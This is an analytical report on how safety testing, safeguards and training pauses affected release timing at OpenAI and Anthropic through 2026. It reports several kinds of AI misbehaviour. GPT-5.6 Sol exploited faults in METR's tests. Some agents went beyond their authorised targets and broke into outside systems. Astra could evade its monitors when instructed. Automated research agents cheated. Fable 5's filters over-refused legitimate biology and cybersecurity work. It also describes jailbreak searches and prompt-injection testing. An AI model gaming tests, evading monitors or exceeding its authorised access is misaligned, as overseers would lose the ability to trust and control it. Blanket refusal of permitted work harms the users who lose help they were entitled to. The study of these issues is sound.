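
Ordinary testing of one model seems rarely to have delayed the next. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 by four weeks, and Claude Fable 5 followed Opus 4.8 by 12 days. Neither company is likely to have trained and tested the later model in that time, so work on the two models must have overlapped. For most releases up to mid-2026, shorter testing would therefore have led to earlier releases but not to more models.

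OpenAI's newer rules may work differently. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. It wrote that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases". It gave no figures, and it had an interest in appearing careful while it was asking for common rules. But the claim is plausible, because engineers can't use a model to help build its successor until it passes the review for internal use.

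A compulsory waiting period could have either effect, depending on what it blocks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, LessWrong, 2026) distinguishes between blocking public release, internal use and the training of later checkpoints. It favours blocking internal use for at least 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, counted from the day the developer files a fingerprint of the model with an auditor. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is a narrower rule of this kind. Blocking further training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements in method would accumulate during the wait. Even under the milder rule, staff at a company that finishes a model every 8 weeks would always be working with an older generation, because a newer model would be finished before a 90-day wait ended.

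By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's six months of testing would be hard to repeat. OpenAI's main versions have come out about 11 weeks apart. To test each one for 26 weeks without slowing the series, OpenAI would have to test two or three at once, and each would be about 7 points behind its newest finished model by the time it was released. Frequent releases push a company towards shorter tests even if its attitude to risk has not changed.

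### Releases that did not wait

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 without waiting for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, to complete an assessment. Apollo had received a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second on 26 January, and expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this in the system card, but it could have delayed the release.

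Safety reports can also come late. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but the outside testing described in its system card continued until late June, so a complete account of that testing couldn't have existed until about six weeks after the launch. Some of the later testing may have covered features that OpenAI had not yet switched on, which would make the delay less serious. Findings reported after a launch can lead to a fix or a withdrawal, but they can't hold up the release or influence the decision to launch. Anyone who uses system cards to measure caution needs to check when the tests took place as well as how long the cards are.

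In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's system cards often run to hundreds of pages and take a lot of effort before release, which the company could have spent on maximising its commercial advantage. This is probably true, but the effort he describes is staff time, which Leike would call a development tax. It need not delay the release if people write the card while others are still training and testing the model. Apollo received its second checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 26 January 2026, the day the essay was published according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic was evidently willing to put a great deal of work into documenting a model without giving outsiders much time to examine it.

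A restricted release lets a company keep its release date while it continues testing. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had spent multiple weeks before this preview looking for weaknesses in its safeguards, and testing continued during the preview. METR published its findings on 26 June 2026, and general release followed on 9 July. OpenAI called the whole process its most extensive evaluation period yet. Because the government requested the restriction, the extra time cannot all be attributed to OpenAI's own caution.

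### Shorter tests and less testing

A shorter test period doesn't prove that a company is testing less, because automated tests can run on many chips at once. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on any forbidden request. That search would take about 80 years on one chip but only about three days on 10,000.

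Companies can also reuse earlier work. AI News reported that four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its safety framework to rely more on automated evaluations. OpenAI's reason was that updates had become more frequent and depended less on major new training runs. If a new model is mostly an old one with some further training, testers can still use many of the old results to decide where to look. Some testing also now happens before the period that outsiders can see. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes companies that evaluate models throughout development instead of relying on a final check.

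These explanations have limits. Automation speeds up existing tests, but Apollo had difficulty with Opus 4.6 because it needed new ones. Reusing tests also becomes riskier as models change. When METR ran its standard software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests so often that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR uses these tasks to estimate the longest job, measured by how long it would take a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. More computing would not have resolved this, because people had to decide what the behaviour meant.

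More time might not have settled the question either. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, but warned that future models might learn to hide such behaviour better. It wrote that ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide.

OpenAI has since begun longer examinations that are not tied to a single launch. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside organisations. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, and Transluce will have six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027. Researchers said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*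 (2026) that the access is much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo will still have far longer than the few days it had with Opus 4.6, and OpenAI can keep releasing models in the meantime.

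## Measured effects of safety methods on the product

Long tests can delay a model, but safety training and filters change the product itself, so customers notice them even when a model comes out on schedule. Researchers can measure these effects more cleanly than they can compare companies, because they can test the same model with and without a safety method, which holds the company, its budget and its staff constant. The results vary greatly by method. Training a model to do what users want has mostly made it more useful, whereas filters against dangerous requests cost money and give an ordinary customer little in return.

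### Training on human feedback

The standard experiment is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which could continue a piece of text but often ignored what the user was asking for. They trained it further in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts. Most of these prompts were the contractors' own, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
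2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings, for about 33,000 prompts, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer.
3. The first model answered another 31,000 prompts, all from customers. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to earn higher scores.

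One technique could serve both safety and sales because the reward model learns whatever the contractors prefer. They can make the assistant better by rewarding useful answers and safer by rewarding polite refusals of dangerous requests.

Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. They also compared models of equal size. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 it came from 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training run took about 1.6% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was better than investing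 in a bigger model.

The training also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original pretraining data into the third step recovered most of the loss, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Its improvement on customers' prompts is a better guide to commercial value, since those academic tests did not resemble what people were paying OpenAI for.

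It is less clear how much of this was a safety gain. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be toxic, and it was no less biased. People liked it mainly because it did as they asked, which is safe only if they ask for harmless things.

### Harmlessness and model size

Anthropic tested the harder case, in which a model must also decline some requests. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already found that modest alignment methods did not hurt the performance of large models. Bai, Jones and colleagues then collected two sets of human judgements for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In one, contractors picked the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they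 tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, so that training could discourage such answers.

The training made small models worse at a wide range of language tasks. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better at tasks given without examples, and did as well as before when given examples. The training also made models already specialised in code better at programming. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research done only on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

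They also measured a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model that had learned mainly from judgements of one chose the wrong answer on the other much more often than it would have by chance. This makes sense, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but unhelpful. Larger reward models handled a mixture of both sets of judgements better.

The loss of usefulness from safety methods has not always shrunk as models have grown. In 2022, the harmful requests were for things like toxic language or a plan to rob a bank, and customers lost almost nothing when models refused them. The most valuable skills of a 2026 model include finding software flaws and designing molecules, and these are also the dangerous ones. A bigger model may be better at telling a defender from an attacker, but it also has more useful skills that must be withheld from attackers.

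### Filters on requests and answers

For the most dangerous subjects, developers now add separate filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content that is separate from the constitution governing Claude's character. A language model generates many examples of each kind, and Anthropic uses them to train two classifiers, smaller models that sort text. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through.

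Sharma and colleagues tested a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests, and increased the computing needed to answer by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% for the model without them.

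The best-known result in the same work comes from an early prototype. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, 405 invited testers found no general method of defeating it, but it refused far more legitimate requests than the version described above. The experiment therefore does not show that a single system both withstood human attackers and refused few legitimate requests.

A computing overhead of 23.7% means that a company with a fixed number of chips can serve about 19% fewer requests. This overhead comes from running the model, and it delays a new model only if the extra chips come from research. It also seems to be falling. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up paper, compares four designs. The one chosen for production first checks each exchange with a "linear probe", a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already computed while answering, and has a second stage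 that uses more computing. The paper reports that this design was the most robust of the four and needed the least computing overall, with refusal rates it describes as acceptable.

In a hypothetical two-stage system where a first check sent only one exchange in ten to the old classifiers, their overhead would fall from 23.7% to about 2.4%, and the first check would add a small amount. Research that reduces this overhead is safety research, but its main commercial effect is to make caution less expensive for the company.

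### Over-refusal in Claude Fable

Safeguards can heavily affect a few professions even when the average refusal rate is low. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable Claude model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose this broad block because it could not yet separate dangerous questions from harmless ones precisely enough, and waiting until it could would have delayed general access "by weeks or months".

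Anthropic replaced the filter on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, and reported that the new one sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Holding Fable 5 until then would have delayed it by about as long as Anthropic's usual gap between main versions in 2026. The real delay could have been shorter if a waiting launch had made the work more urgent, or longer if public use helped to expose the filter's mistakes. In Leike's terms, Anthropic accepted a performance tax to avoid a time-to-deployment tax. A researcher who looked only at launch dates would miss this caution, which greatly affected people who wanted help with biology.

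Outside tests indicate how unevenly the safeguard affected users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Artificial Analysis's general tests, the model handed about 8% of tasks to the weaker model, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The safeguard was a minor nuisance for most office workers but removed most of a virologist's reason to buy the model. Anthropic still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design after the August update.

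Complaints about these interruptions helped shape the next version. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic presented changes to price, data storage and safeguards as responses to customer feedback, and promised programmers about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to depend less on Claude.

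The 60% reflects a change in the rules as well as a gain in accuracy. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though it still diverts requests to write code that exploits them. A company can always reduce over-refusal by permitting more. Whether that improves or weakens the safeguard depends on whether the newly permitted requests were dangerous, which the 60% figure does not measure.

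The launch also provided a rare direct measurement of how safeguards affect a current model's performance. Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks that a model carries out on its own, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. When a safeguard stopped Fable 5.1 on a cybersecurity task, the older Claude Opus 4.8 finished it.

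The difference of 5.1 points is more than a third of the improvement from Fable 5, which scored 42.0%, to Fable 5.1. This difference is only a rough estimate, since Anthropic gave no margin of error for this test and the standard error on a related one was about four points per model. Mythos 5.1 has safeguards too, so a model with none might have scored higher still. Programming tests include more security work than most customers do, so the average customer probably lost much less performance.

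An experiment in *BioFirewall* (2026) suggests that blocking more danger doesn't necessarily mean annoying legitimate users more. The researchers gave three Claude models biological sequences to screen, some of which were for toxins and others harmless, and recorded how often each model refused to look at them.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
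| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused harmless sequences more than five times as often as Opus 4.8, but their uncertainty ranges for toxins overlap, so there is little evidence that it was safer. Haiku 4.5 examined every sequence and cleared every toxin and all but one of the harmless sequences, so it rarely over-refused but provided no protection against toxins. A refusal also doesn't prove that a model recognised a toxin, since the model may avoid anything that looks like biology. Still, the comparison suggests that a company could remove much of the over-refusal without giving up protection, if it knew how to make one model as discerning as another.

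### Safety that customers want

OpenAI distinguishes between the danger that malicious people could use its GPT-6 Astra model for attacks and the danger that the model could take harmful actions nobody authorised. Protections against these two dangers have different commercial effects. Legitimate customers gain little from protection against malicious users and have to put up with the refusals it causes, but they benefit directly from protection against unauthorised actions.

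OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra is much better in this second respect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Without the product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

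OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra also resisted malicious instructions hidden in outside material, such as web pages, in 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about one in 27 attempts to about one in 480. Customers can give an agent like this more work and spend less time checking it.

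These results are weaker evidence than the comparison between Fable and Mythos. Astra is a different model from Sol, more capable and trained differently throughout, so the improvement can't be attributed to one safety method. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a clarification that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. A fall in observed misbehaviour is weaker evidence of better behaviour when a model is harder to monitor, though OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall.

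Astra's launch also brought drawbacks. OpenAI now monitors every task in which the public model uses tools, which it says takes significant computing power. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports OpenAI's warning that safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse or unauthorised behaviour, and may then slow, pause or stop a customer's work. Monitoring falls between the two kinds of method. It can save a customer from a serious accident, but it burdens the customer on every task, including the great majority in which nothing would have gone wrong.

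A rough test for any safety method is whether well-informed customers would switch it off if they could. Few would give up training that keeps an agent within its instructions, but many biologists would switch off the filters on Fable. Anthropic's programmes for vetted professionals exist partly to let them work without those filters.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Astra and Sol are also hard to compare because a more capable model may do better on safety tests without any extra safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

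The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine the 12 scores into the one weighted score that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and 0% means there is no relationship.

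Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this standard the two alignment measures were much like additional capability tests. The computing power used to train a model predicted its alignment scores about equally well.

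Much of the correlation exists before alignment training starts. Ren and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench analysis on base models, which had not been trained for chat, and still found a correlation of 64.2%. This partly answers the objection that the correlation might reflect two real improvements that happened together, since companies that could afford bigger models could also afford better alignment training.

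The finding is about benchmarks and does not mean that every safety method is really capability work. Ren and colleagues found some safety benchmarks with little connection to capability, and stressed that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The models are very old by 2026 standards, so the exact percentages may no longer apply. But the problem affects the evidence on InstructGPT. Its main result, that people preferred its answers, is strong evidence that the product improved but much weaker evidence that it became safer.

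When scores on a safety benchmark rise with capability, it is harder to tell whether safety progress is linked to release speed. A company that trains larger models and releases them quickly will score higher on such a benchmark even if its safety researchers achieve nothing. Safety progress and fast releases would then appear together because capability produces both. To avoid this, a researcher needs to measure how much a method improves safety while capability stays roughly the same.

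### Automated alignment research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI can speed up alignment research. It gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small open models, including flattery, deception, made-up facts and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip and shared the results.

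A separate evaluator scored each method on several safety benchmarks and rejected any that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This is a narrow check for an alignment tax. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

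Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and made a measurable improvement.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have looked good by luck. A better interpretation is that agents can try far more ideas than people. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

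Another test in the same study is closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Years earlier, OpenAI had needed at least about three months to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. If results like this hold up, a company could do much of this work in days, and alignment would delay releases less.

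The study has limits that matter for that conclusion. The audit covered only the ten faults, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The researchers caught and excluded these cases but expect agents that try harder to hide their cheating to be more difficult to police.

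Much alignment research involves judgements that people find hard to check, such as whether a set of tests shows that a model is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated researchers could produce convincing work on these questions with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent is deceptive. The developer would then release the model sooner and with more confidence, although the danger had not changed. Benchmarks remove much of this risk from the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but a developer has no benchmark for a fault that nobody has yet seen.

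Some faults also take a long time to observe. An agent can test a fix for flattery in under an hour, but a fault that appears only after two days of independent work takes two days to test once. In 48 hours, five agents each running one test at a time would try five methods instead of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Automation is likely to save the most time on common, easily measured faults, many of which customers already complain about. It is likely to save the least on the rare faults that give a company its best reason to delay a release.

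## Models held back and training runs paused

Companies sometimes withhold a finished model from the public, or stop training one partway through, and give safety as the reason. These cases are the most direct evidence that caution delays releases, because each involves a specific model and decision. The length of the delay is harder to determine, since usually only the company knows when the model would otherwise have come out.

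The earliest cases mostly arose from concerns about how people might use a model. Most of the 2026 pauses followed incidents in which AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set, and in some cases reached other organisations' systems.

### Finished models kept from the public

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It released the full model nine months later. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2. OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models, so the delay probably cost it little.

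Anthropic may have lost far more from its first delay. It trained the original Claude in the spring of 2022 and later said it had chosen to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude became available only in March 2023. Nobody can know whether Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT if it had been released earlier, particularly since Anthropic was then small and little known.

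A much shorter delay came in February 2025. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, safety staff warned Amodei shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. If the tests had confirmed the danger, Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards and, if those weren't ready, for deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release. A week's delay is too short to show up in release records, so there may have been others that went unreported.

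Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for much longer. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the delay had lasted from February to June and that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic announced the model in April, said it was too dangerous for the public and gave it only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with safeguards against high-risk requests.

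The hold delayed Mythos's release by about four months, but it did not slow Anthropic's overall pace of releases. Customers got Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May while Mythos stayed restricted.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of Amodei's claim about the lead. When Fable 5 came out in June, it scored about the same as GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in late April. If Mythos was already that good in February and Anthropic had released it then, Anthropic would have had the best public model for about two to three months. Instead, Anthropic was 5.8 points behind OpenAI on the public index in late April. On this reading, Anthropic trailed that spring because of caution rather than weaker research.

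The assumption about February is the weakest part of this estimate. Anthropic had probably improved the model by June, so the version it held back may have been worse than Fable 5 and the lost lead smaller. An early release might also have led OpenAI to launch its own model sooner. Still, "several months" is about right, whereas outsiders can't make even a rough estimate for most of the later pauses.

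Tech Trenches complains that this four-month delay got only a defensive post on X months later, while a six-week delay in November came with a legislative programme. The contrast is a little unfair, since Anthropic had said publicly in April that it was withholding Mythos. The late post also counts against the view that announced caution is mainly publicity, because a company that wanted credit for giving up a lead would hardly have waited until October to mention it.

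### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work after its July 2026 incident, and they resumed at different times. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its later statement on Astra describe four of them:

- OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
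- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured the training environments and extended its monitoring.
- It held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August.
- In mid-August it was still holding up a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment jobs moved first.

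Much else carried on. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer-facing products all continued.

OpenAI also slowed the release of Astra itself. It announced the delay on 7 August but had never given a release date, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted, so outsiders could not calculate how late the model would be. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, but that does not establish how long the delay was.

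OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol. The median gap between its main versions had been 77 days. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, so Astra would probably have followed Sol even sooner without the pause. Someone looking only at release dates would conclude that OpenAI had sped up that summer and would miss the pause.

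The large RL run that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, so the delay would mostly affect later models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions at launch, so most customers were still waiting for them after the official release date.

Under the summer changes, if OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are also expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Some of these pauses may last only hours, and outsiders will rarely hear about them, but together they could take up a noticeable amount of researchers' time.

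A pause can also have benefits that make up for some of the delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that OpenAI would have lost more of its researchers without a pause. Replacing experienced researchers could easily take longer than two weeks.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI began another pause on 20 September, halting RL training and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This pause was shorter than the one in the summer but broader, because it covered internal use as well as training. During the pause, OpenAI tested its research environments with teams of AI agents and repaired the weaknesses they found.

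During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. If it replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better model than OpenAI had intended, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 was due. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, almost exactly OpenAI's usual interval, so the release dates alone don't show that a version was cancelled. If GPT-6.1 had come out as planned, OpenAI might have released two main versions in those 75 days.

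The public capability scores are too imprecise to confirm or refute OpenAI's claim, as The Free Press Journal summarised it, that the September pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The frontier advances about 14 ECI points a year, or 0.4 points in 11 days. Including the two-week pause in the summer raises the total to about one point, but the range of uncertainty for OpenAI's best model in August was six points wide. The pauses may have delayed OpenAI by more than the number of days suggests, because teams lose time restarting work and moving it to new systems, or by less, because some research continued throughout.

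### Anthropic's summer pause

In mid-August, OpenAI announced its pause. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report in which it concluded that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents it disclosed in late July. Part of that pause almost certainly fell in August, so anyone comparing the companies in the middle of the month didn't yet know about it. The order in which companies announce pauses is clearly a bad guide to which paused first. The earlier report and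 the pause don't necessarily contradict each other, because the pause covered only some training and a company can pause without believing it has to.

During Anthropic's training pause, product teams also stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers security and safeguard work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its previous work. Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 in the same week as the disclosure.

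Both companies were responding to similar incidents within a few weeks, which would produce similar pauses even if neither was watching the other. The pauses are therefore not clear evidence of the copying that the race to the top predicts.

### Amodei's two essays and what Anthropic did

In September, in the first of his two essays on pacing, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators confirming that the company had done so, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own was giving outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's.

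Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Tech Trenches treats the timing as significant, but the launch did not break a promise, because Amodei had not promised fewer or later releases. It shows that the essay is poor evidence of any slowdown at Anthropic that month. Anthropic kept the promise it had made. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were inside the company by 30 November.

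The second essay, on 30 November, reported actual delays. One was a six-week delay to pretraining, according to Amodei's post on X, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The hold on releases is a separate measure with no fixed length. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and Scripps News both correctly applied the six weeks to the early training of Anthropic's next model, but Johnson wrote that the delay applied to the public release of its latest one.

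#### The pretraining delay

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January, and may delay it again if its safety and security work is not far enough along. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that better protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft.

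This delay comes before training, so it will not change the next model's time to release. Unless Anthropic makes up the lost weeks, the next generation will arrive at least six weeks later than planned, probably in 2027. Until then, Anthropic can keep releasing improved versions of its existing models, so customers may not notice the delay.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the frontier's usual pace, ECI scores rise about 1.6 points in six weeks, which is well within the index's margin of error. But losing six weeks would use up half of a company's three-month lead.

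METR, working inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, a six-week full stop would forgo as much progress as a stop of about twelve weeks would have in 2025. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and postponing pretraining is far from a full stop.

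Amodei also wrote in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is small by comparison, and he presents it as a first step.

#### The hold on new releases

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. Amodei wrote that the pause had delayed some launches, but he did not name the models or give their original launch dates. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

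These measures delay releases, and the limit on employees may also slow research. Neither effect was visible in the release record by the end of November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days after Opus 5.5, which was slightly shorter than the company's median gap of 56 days earlier in the year. Either the hold began after that launch or it covered other models. Main versions come about eight weeks apart, so outsiders could not expect to notice a missing release before January.

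#### The 14-day rule

When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff must wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait.

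The progress lost by waiting depends on how much the new model helps researchers. If they work 10% faster with it than with the old one, two weeks without it sets them back a little over one day. If it doubles their speed, the same two weeks sets them back a full week, and a 90-day wait sets them back 45 days. The rule therefore slows a company only slightly while AI contributes little to its own development, and more as that contribution grows. Its supporters would want this, since the rule is meant to keep people involved when AI starts to build its own successors. But the company also has more reason to abandon the rule when the rule starts to matter.

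Anthropic's rivals have shown no sign yet of slowing in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. These launches are weak evidence either way, because both companies must have trained the models before Amodei's second essay appeared.

### Delays from performance problems and government orders

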